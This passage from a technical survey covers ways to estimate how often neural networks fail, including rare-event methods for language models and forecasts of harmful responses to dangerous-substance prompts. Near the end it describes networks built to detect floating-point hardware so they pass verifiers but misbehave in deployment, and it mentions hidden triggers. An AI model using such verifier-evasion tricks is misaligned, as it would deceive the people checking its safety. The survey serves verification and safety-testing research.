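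- if p > θ + η, it answers "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

If p lies between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

PROVERO saves samples by trying easier questions first. To distinguish p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂, it draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

samples. With δ = 0.01, distinguishing 0.1 from 0.101 takes about 4.6 million samples, but distinguishing 0.15 from 0.25 takes only about 870. If the limit is 0.1 and the true rate is 0.3, the easier test is enough, because a rate above 0.25 is certainly above 0.101. PROVERO starts with wide gaps on both sides of the limit and halves them until a test gives an answer.

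For this example, with η = 0.001, Baluta and colleagues report needing 4,246 samples, compared with over 55 million for estimating p directly. Across their experiments on handwritten digits, PROVERO needed 27 to 687 times fewer samples than direct estimation. However, they used a loose bound to calculate how many samples direct estimation needs. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead reduces the 55 million to about 10.6 million, and the savings to a factor of between 5 and 130.

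PROVERO handled image classifiers with up to 50 million hidden units and reached an answer in more than 95% of cases. It is less suitable for very low limits because its tolerance is absolute. One experiment used a limit of θ = 0.0001 and a tolerance of η = 0.001, so the guarantee of a "no" began only at 0.0011, eleven times the limit.

### When failures are rare

An estimate that can be off by one percentage point is useless for a failure with probability 10⁻⁶, yet such failures can matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with probability 10⁻⁶ per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

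When failures are rare, the tester needs an error that is small relative to the failure probability p, as in an (ε, δ) guarantee. The estimate p̂ from n independent samples has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(np) when p is small, so the number of samples must grow in proportion to 1/p to keep the relative error fixed.

| True probability of failure | Samples for an error within 10%, 95% confidence | Samples for NPAQ's default guarantee (a factor of 1.8, 80% confidence) |
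|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,500 | 60 |
| 0.001 | 384,000 | 6,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 384 million | 6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 384 billion | 6 billion |

The last column corresponds to about six expected failures in the sample. Counting has the advantage there because the number of failing inputs had little effect on NPAQ's running time.

If a tester sees no failures in n random samples, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability p is below about 3/n. This is because the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After 18,400 runs without a failure, p could still be 0.016%, which would mean about 400,000 failures a day at ChatGPT's volume. But an exact count of zero rules out every failure that the formula covers.

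### Why cleverer sampling has limits

If one network never fails, and another gives the same outputs except for a failure on one of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a method that only runs the networks can't tell them apart until it tries that input.

A method that also uses the network's weights may do better, but, like approximate counting, it can't be fast on every network unless NP = RP. Suppose such a method ran in polynomial time and found a failing input at least half the time whenever one existed. Since a binarized network can represent any CNF formula, we could use the method to test satisfiability, answering "satisfiable" if it returned an input that satisfied the formula and "unsatisfiable" otherwise. A "satisfiable" answer would always be correct, and a satisfiable formula would be labeled "unsatisfiable" at most half the time. Satisfiability would therefore be in RP, and so would every other problem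 in NP, because satisfiability is NP-complete.

An estimator that returned only a number would lead to the same conclusion, because we could fix x₁ to true, see whether the estimate was zero, and continue variable by variable until we had a complete assignment to check.

Counters have the same limit, but their SAT solvers can often use a formula's structure to find a solution that random inputs would almost never hit.

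### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the change:

P(failure) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if x fails, and 0 otherwise].

Here p(x) is the probability of x under the intended distribution. In the three-bit example, f fails only on 001, which has probability 0.045. Let q always set x₃ to 1 and choose x₁ and x₂ with fair coins. Then 001 appears a quarter of the time, and each appearance counts as 0.045/0.25 = 0.18 of a failure. The average is still 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045, but the variance per sample drops from 0.043 to 0.006, so the same accuracy takes about a seventh of the samples.

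The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as q can produce every failing input. If q always set x₂ to 0, it would never produce 011, and the estimate for f₂ would settle at 0.045 instead of 0.05 with no sign that anything was wrong.

An accuracy guarantee also requires a bound B on p(x)/q(x) over the failing inputs. Hoeffding's inequality then still applies, with the number of samples multiplied by B². For f, B is 0.18, which reduces the 18,400 samples that plain sampling needs to about 600. But a tester who doesn't know which inputs fail has to use the largest ratio over all inputs, which is 1.62 (for the input 101), and then needs about 48,000 samples.

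### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, chose multilevel splitting because importance sampling scales poorly to many inputs. Splitting needs a score s(x) that measures how close the network is to failing. For a classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so the network fails when s(x) ≥ 0. A series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0 breaks a small probability into larger ones:

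P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ the last level before 0).

The version that Webb and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and set the first level so that a tenth of them reach it.
2. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
3. Change each copy through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. (The rule for accepting steps keeps the copies in line with the original distribution above that level.)
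4. Set the next level in the same way, and repeat until the level reaches 0.

Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about nine stages. The random steps in each stage use 10 million runs, so the total is below 100 million, compared with the 6 billion that plain sampling needs for even a rough estimate.

One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier had already settled 500 properties of this network and found violations of 172. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per property found no violation for eight of the 172, while splitting found at least one for each. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and about three minutes with plain sampling. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where it agreed with plain sampling whenever failures were common enough to compare the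 two.

A nonzero estimate comes with a failing input, so it proves that the network can fail. The guarantee on the probability is weaker. The estimate is unbiased if the samples at each level are perfect and the score varies continuously. But a finite number of random steps gives only approximate samples, and a binarized network's scores take only finitely many values. If the score doesn't change as inputs get closer to a failure, as with a well-hidden trigger, it can't be used to guide the copies toward one. An estimate of zero means only that the running estimate fell below a chosen cutoff.

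Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned splitting into a test of whether the probability of failure is below a critical level. They derived guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples.

### Samples inside a verifier

Mangal, Nori and Orso predicted in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that checking such properties would require combining the two approaches. BaB-prob, for example, splits on neurons and then estimates the probability of each region from samples.

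*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling earlier in the process, to estimate the range of each neuron's value. Verifiers such as CROWN need these ranges, but the proven ones are often too wide. The paper's method runs the network on random inputs and takes the smallest and largest values observed as the range. The argument resembles the one for a sample with no failures. After 4,603 samples, we can be 99% confident that at most one input in 1,000 gives a neuron a value below the smallest observed.

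This doesn't show how far below the value might fall, so Marzari and colleagues add bounds from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. With at least 99% confidence, they certified perturbations up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as two earlier probabilistic methods could. The result is less certain than a proof, so the method suits problems an ordinary verifier can't finish.

### How often a language model fails

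Large language models are far too big for the encodings described earlier, and nobody can write the distribution of real prompts as literal weights, but random sampling still works. A developer can draw 18,400 prompts from a usage log, generate one response to each and check the responses. This gives the failure rate on prompts like those in the log to within one percentage point. Recent research concentrates on failures too rare to measure this way.

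Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, specified the prompt distribution exactly. They used eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal text and random English words, in which each token (a word or part of a word) is independent of the others, much like giving each bit its own literal weights. They estimated how often transformers with one, two or four layers would output a particular target token when the models always output their top-ranked token.

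The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton measured these by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in that many prompts, so the lowest measured values are rough.

Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times. Two used importance sampling, with gradients to find tokens that made the target more likely. A third, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), split the model's internal activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined n samples into n² artificial ones. It did not search for prompts that produce the target.

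On the four-layer model, the better importance sampling method was typically wrong by a factor of about 5, QLD by about 9 and the best constant guess by about 14. These errors were measured after a calibration step that uses the true probabilities, so the methods would probably do worse in practice. All three are well above the factor of 1.8 that NPAQ guarantees.

Importance sampling performed best here, but it has to find prompts that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

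In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object to the calibration step because a developer would not know the true probabilities. They also found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. Their alternative applies multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the prompts. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. QLD could do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. Splitting's guarantee carries over only to the extent that the distribution they fitted to the activations matches the real one.

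Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a rare response. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They drew samples from several distributions that favour such text to different degrees, then reweighted the combined results.

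Liu and colleagues adapt splitting to text generation. Their method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group them by how likely each seems to end in failure. It then copies responses in the promising groups and drops some of the others. Each response has a weight, and the copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged. For example, if a group with a total weight of 0.01 grows to 50 responses, each gets a weight of 0.0002. The total weight of the failing responses at the end is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability however the method forms the groups, although poor groups make it less precise.

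A result for one prompt does not give the failure rate in deployment. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which also fixes the prompt, notes that the risk in deployment may be an average over many prompts. That average can depend heavily on a few of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this concentration of risk to make forecasts. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model's response shows a given harmful behaviour, even if no sampled response does. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values, assuming that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

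Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 6.1 and then 4.1, so the forecast for p is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

The forecasting method was tested on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts was too low 72% of the time.

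These warnings are useful, but they have no confidence level. They also depend on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is doubtful when attackers adapt.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Suitable method | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are fairly common (above about 1%) | Plain sampling | An absolute error, with a chosen confidence |
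| The only question is whether the rate is below a limit that is not too small | PROVERO | The right answer with a chosen confidence, except just above the limit |
| Failures are rare, the network is small and binarized, and the weights are simple fractions | Approximate weighted counting, such as DeWeight | A relative error, with a chosen confidence |
| The answer must be certain and there are only a few continuous inputs | Branch and bound, such as PV | Bounds that always hold |
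| Failures are rare, and a score shows how close the network is to failing | Multilevel splitting | A real failing input if the estimate is above zero, but usually no error bound |
| Failures are rare, and the tester knows roughly where they are | Importance sampling | Correct on average, with an error bound only if the ratios p(x)/q(x) have a known limit |
| A fixed prompt rarely leads a language model to fail | The splitting method of Liu and colleagues | Correct on average |
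| A language model will receive far more prompts than anyone can test | The forecasts of Jones and colleagues | None |
| An attacker chooses the inputs, or no failure is acceptable | A yes/no verifier | A proof or a counterexample, if it finishes |

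## How far to trust the probability

A weighted count can be exact and still give the wrong probability of failure, because it relies on an assumed input distribution. The network that runs in practice may also differ from the one in the formula. A user can often work out in advance how much harm such errors could do.

### Two limits on a wrong distribution

Let Q be the distribution that the user specified and P the true one. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

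t = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

Failure of the network is one of these events, so the computed probability of failure is off by at most t.

This limit is useful when failures are common. If t = 0.01 and the computed probability is 20%, the true probability lies between 19% and 21%. But if the computed probability is one in a million, the true one could be anything from zero to just over 1%. For conditional probabilities, the possible error grows to 2t divided by the specified probability of the condition. A condition such as "the input is close to this digit" can be so unlikely that the limit is useless.

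A limit on ratios works better for rare failures. Suppose that P(x) ≤ r · Q(x) for every failing input x. Adding up both sides over the failing inputs gives

P(failure) ≤ r · Q(failure).

With r = 2, a computed probability of one in a million means a true probability of at most two in a million.

In the three-bit example, suppose x₁ is 0 with probability 0.15 instead of the specified 0.1. Then t = 0.05 and r = 1.5. The probability that f fails rises from 0.045 to 0.0675, so it changes by less than t and grows by a factor of exactly r.

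Like the tilt, this ratio grows quickly with the number of bits. If each of 100 literal weights may be 5% too low, r is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, so the true probability could be 13% when the computed one is 0.1%. This is the worst case, where all the errors are in the same direction on every failing input.

The probability of failure under noise around an image is usually less sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution. If the true flip probability is 0.0105 instead of 0.01, the true weight of each flipped pixel is 5% higher than the assumed weight, while the weights of unflipped pixels are almost right. For failures with at most five flipped pixels, r is therefore at most 1.05⁵, or about 1.28.

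### Which weights matter

Researchers have long asked how much an error in one number can change a conclusion drawn from a Bayesian network. In an example from *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011), changing one entry of a probability table from 0.02 to 0.036 moved the answer to a query by 15 percentage points. Changing another entry from 0.01 to 0.0047 had an equally large effect. In another case from the paper, an infinitesimal change to an entry moves the answer by 50 points.

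These effects are easier to understand in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). Going from 0.02 to 0.036 multiplies the odds by 1.83. The paper proves that the relative change in an entry's odds limits the relative change in the odds of any query. A tiny absolute change can therefore have a large effect only when the entry is close to 0 or 1. Many noise probabilities are in that range, so the difference between 0.001 and 0.0001 can matter.

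The same idea gives a limit for conditional probabilities that does not depend on how likely the condition is. If P(x)/Q(x) always lies between a and b, replacing Q with P changes the odds of failure, given any condition, by at most a factor of b/a, because it multiplies the weight of the failing inputs by at most b and that of the others by at least a. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) uses a distance between distributions that limits changes to conditional probabilities in a similar way.

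That paper also works backwards, finding the smallest change to a probability table that would make a query cross a chosen threshold. For independent bits this is easy, because the probability of failure is a straight-line function of each bit's probability pᵢ:

P(failure) = pᵢ · P(failure | xᵢ = 1) + (1 − pᵢ) · P(failure | xᵢ = 0).

Two weighted counts determine the whole line. The network f₂ never fails when x₁ = 1 and fails half the time when x₁ = 0. It therefore meets a requirement that allows failures 10% of the time as long as x₁ is 0 with probability at most 0.2, which is twice the specified value. A user who doesn't know the exact probability may still be fairly confident that it is not more than twice the estimate.

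### Assumed independence

Varying the literal weights does not test the assumption that the bits are independent. Suppose two features each occur in 1% of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together in 0.01% of inputs. If they always occur together, the figure is 1%, a hundred times higher. In general, for two events with probabilities p and q,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q),

and some form of dependence achieves each limit.

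The gap widens with more features. For example, a hidden trigger might consist of four pixels, each of which is black in 1% of images. If the pixels were independent, all four would be black in one of every 100 million images, but the true figure could be as high as 1%. A scratch that often crosses all four pixels would bring it close to 1%.

Each network in the three-bit example has a failure condition that fixes certain bits, so the same reasoning gives limits for all three:

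| Network | Probability of failure, independent bits | Range over every possible dependence |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0.045 | 0 to 0.1 |
| f₂ | 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 |
| h | 0.405 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Network h is the worst whether or not the independence assumption holds, because its lowest possible probability is three times the highest possible for any other network. Someone who only had to choose a network could stop the analysis here.

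### Carrying a set of distributions through a network

Larger networks need a systematic method. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes one that starts from a set of distributions instead of a single distribution. The user divides each input's range into intervals and sets lower and upper limits on the probability of each. The user also sets limits on the copula, the function that combines the separate distributions into a joint one. The widest limits allow any dependence between the inputs.

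The method then processes one layer at a time:

1. Choose one interval for each input, which gives a box, and use the copula limits to bound the probability of that box. Do this for every combination of intervals.
2. Use interval arithmetic to find the range of each neuron's weighted sum over each box.
3. Apply the activation function to the ends of each range. For ReLU neurons, merge all the ranges that include zero or negative values.
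4. Use the probabilities of the boxes to work out new copula limits for the neurons, and continue with the next layer.

Output ranges that lie entirely inside the failure region contribute to the lower bound on the probability of failure, and ranges that only partly overlap it contribute to the upper bound. The true probability lies between these bounds for every distribution in the original set.

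For example, let x₁ be uniform between −2 and 2, let x₂ be uniform between −1 and 1, and suppose a neuron computes x₁ − x₂. Splitting both ranges at zero gives four boxes. The result can exceed 2 only in the box where x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, so the probability of that box is an upper bound on the probability of exceeding 2. The bound is 25% if the inputs are independent. If their dependence is unknown, the box could have any probability up to 50%, so the bound is 50%. Splitting the ranges more finely would bring these bounds closer to the exact values, which are 6.25% under independence and at most 25% under any dependence.

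Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the full method, so it has no experimental results. There is some evidence from simpler methods in a set of seminar slides by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*. Their small test network has the same two input ranges and two hidden ReLU neurons, which receive x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Its outputs are the difference and the sum of the hidden neurons' values. With normally distributed inputs, a method that tracks each neuron's distribution separately gave these bounds:

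| Event | Independent inputs | Unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|
| First output is at most −2 | 0% to 1% | 0% to 5% |
| Second output is at least 2 | 0% to 20% | 0% to 59% |

Dropping the independence assumption raised the upper bounds by factors of about five and three. However, for the second output, none of this increase reflects real uncertainty about the inputs. That output is at least 2 exactly when x₁ is at least 1, so the probability of this event depends only on the distribution of x₁, not on how the inputs depend on each other. A more precise method in the slides puts the probability between 6.6% and 6.7%. The simpler method gives a much higher upper bound because it does not track that both hidden neurons depend on x₁.

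Carrying a copula through the network is meant to preserve this kind of information. Goubault and colleagues tested a version in which the input copula is known exactly. With uniform inputs and 100 intervals per input, it bounded the probability for the second output, which is actually 25%, between 23% and 27%. Without the copula, the bounds were 5% and 52%. With normal inputs, the bounds improved little, from 0% and 19% without the copula to 5% and 23% with it.

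The full method may require too much computation for networks of practical size, since the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, but dividing each into ten intervals would produce 100,000 boxes. Each of the 50 neurons in the first layer could then have 100,000 ranges, and the grid for their joint distribution could have up to 10²⁵⁰ points. Merging ranges reduces the computation but loosens the bounds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) notes that an earlier guaranteed method of this kind also has overly cautious bounds, and it turns to sampling.

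A user may instead know only the means of the inputs and how they vary together. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, considers every distribution with a given mean and covariance. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%, so it reflects how severe failures are as well as how often they happen. The conditions to check are semidefinite programs, a kind of convex optimisation problem.

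Assuming only the mean and standard deviation of an input can leave a wide range of possible failure probabilities. The one-input network in the section on continuous inputs fails when x is above 2. If x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability of failure is 2.3% under a normal distribution, but it can be as high as 20% under other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation.

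### Comparing two estimates

Approximate counting adds an error of its own. With NPAQ's default of ε = 0.8, suppose the estimates for two networks are c₁ and c₂, with c₁ larger. The two errors can multiply, as they do in a conditional probability, so the guarantee settles which network has more failures only if

c₁/c₂ > 1.8² = 3.24,

and even then with a confidence of just 60%.

None of NPAQ's robustness comparisons shows a difference nearly that large. The largest difference between two of the original networks at the same distance is at five flips, where ARCH4 has 1.74 times as many failures as ARCH1. The largest change after adversarial training is a factor of 1.86. A user would need ε below 0.32 to be sure which of two counts is larger when their estimates differ by a factor of 1.74. For ARCH1 and ARCH3 within two flips, where the counts are 561 and 518, ε would have to be about 0.04.

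Actual errors are probably much smaller than the guarantee allows, though. Baluta and colleagues repeated three of their fairness counts with ε set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. For each formula, the highest and lowest estimates differed by no more than about 10%, although the runs with ε = 0.1 took around 16 times as long as those with 0.8. An estimate with ε = 0.1 is within 10% of the truth with at least 80% confidence, so the default estimates were probably off by less than about 22%. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues compared estimates with exact counts, every error was below 20%.

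If errors always stayed below 20%, a 1.5-fold difference would be enough to rank two networks. That is a reasonable working rule, but all three formulas came from one network design trained on census data, and neither comparison used weights. A user who needs a guarantee still has to use a smaller ε, which takes more computation.

Networks that fail on mostly the same inputs are better compared by counting the inputs on which only one of them fails. Suppose one network fails on 1,100 inputs and the other on 1,000, and 990 of these are the same. The totals are too close for an approximate counter to separate, but the first network fails alone on 110 inputs and the second on only 10, a ratio of 11. Even if the errors in these two counts point in opposite directions, the estimates will differ by a factor of at least 11/3.24, or about 3.4, which is enough to show which network fails more often.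 Baluta and colleagues' framework already allows a property to include conditions on several networks at once. The formula is larger, though, because it has to contain both networks.

More precise counting helps little when the input distribution is very uncertain, because the two error factors, 1 + ε and r, multiply. With r = 130, reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 only lowers the total possible error from a factor of 234 to a factor of 143.

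### When someone chooses the input

An attacker chooses an input instead of drawing one from the distribution. If a failing input exists and the attacker can find it, a low probability of failure is no defence. Suppose attackers send a fraction a of all inputs and always succeed, while the remaining inputs fail with probability p. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − a) · p + a.

If p is one in a million and one input in a thousand comes from an attacker, the network fails about once in a thousand inputs, and reducing p further would make no noticeable difference.

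Mangal and colleagues defend their probabilistic definition of robustness by arguing that many networks do not face attackers and that few practical networks would satisfy a worst-case requirement. They add that the usual local version of that requirement is too weak, since it covers only the surroundings of a few test inputs chosen without a clear principle.

Their argument is convincing for sensor noise. It is much weaker for a cheque reader, because people can profit from making the network fail. Verifying the same network may require a probability for scanning errors and a yes/no proof for fraud.

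Projected counting can also combine an input distribution with an attacker, giving the probability that a random image is open to attack. One set of variables describes the original image, with weights for how often such images occur, and another describes up to k pixels that an attacker changes. Projecting onto the first set adds up the weights of all images for which some successful attack exists. The formula needs two copies of the network, one for the original image and one for the altered image.

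Averages can hide serious problems even without an attacker. A cheque reader that misreads 0.1% of digits might make occasional mistakes for everyone, or it might fail every time for one customer in a thousand. Conditional probabilities for different groups of customers would help distinguish these cases.

### The network that runs

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers analyse a network that computes with real numbers, while deployed networks normally use floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point results can depend on the order of operations. With double precision and rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Different hardware adds numbers in different orders, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

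An attacker can exploit differences in floating-point arithmetic between the verifier and the deployed network. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and change their behaviour to match. Such a network can be safe in theory but mislabel most inputs on the target hardware. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because the deployed network would still use floating point.

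Binarized networks are less exposed to this problem because their neurons add up terms of +1 and −1. Floating-point numbers represent such small whole numbers exactly, so the order of addition does not affect the result. Batch normalization still uses real constants, but a developer can avoid these by deploying the whole-number thresholds from the encoding. For other networks, Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, as a promising alternative.

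If the deployed and verified networks give different labels with probability d, their probabilities of failure differ by at most d. A tester can estimate d by running both on random inputs. If they agree on all of 30,000 inputs, d is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. The test has to use the deployment hardware and settings, because these, rather than any particular input, trigger the hidden behaviour. It should also include any steps that prepare the input, such as shrinking a scanned digit and turning it black and white, since the formula usually leaves these steps out.

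### What to report

A probability of failure is hard to interpret without five pieces of information: the event, the condition, the distribution and its source, the guarantee, and the sensitivity to errors in the distribution. The table lists them for one of NPAQ's results, a 16.47% failure rate for ARCH1 at three flips.

| Item | ARCH1 at three flips |
|---|---|
| Event | The network gives an altered image of a digit the wrong label. |
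| Condition | The image differs in exactly three of its 100 pixels from one of 30 test images. |
| Distribution and source | All 161,700 altered versions of an image are equally likely. This matches noise that flips every pixel independently with the same probability, but it is an assumption and does not come from measurements of a scanner. |
| Guarantee | The estimate for each image is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with at least 80% confidence. There is no useful guarantee that all 30 estimates are within this range. |
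| Sensitivity | If the odds of flipping are up to twice as high for some pixels as for others, the failure rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 61%. |

The last row uses the limit on odds. With three flips, the weights of two altered images can differ by a factor of up to 2³, or 8. The odds of failure are 0.1647/0.8353, or about 0.197, and multiplying or dividing them by 8 gives the two ends of the range. The range assumes that pixels still flip independently and that the count is accurate. It is wide because it allows for the most damaging arrangement of flip probabilities. A user who measured the probability for each pixel could replace the range with a single weighted count.

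The condition in the second row also matters, because the result covers only 30 images. Even if every count is exact, an average over 30 random images has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points as an estimate for all handwritten digits of this kind (at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality). A tester could reduce the margin to five points by drawing 738 test images at random, flipping three random pixels in each, and running the network once on each result.
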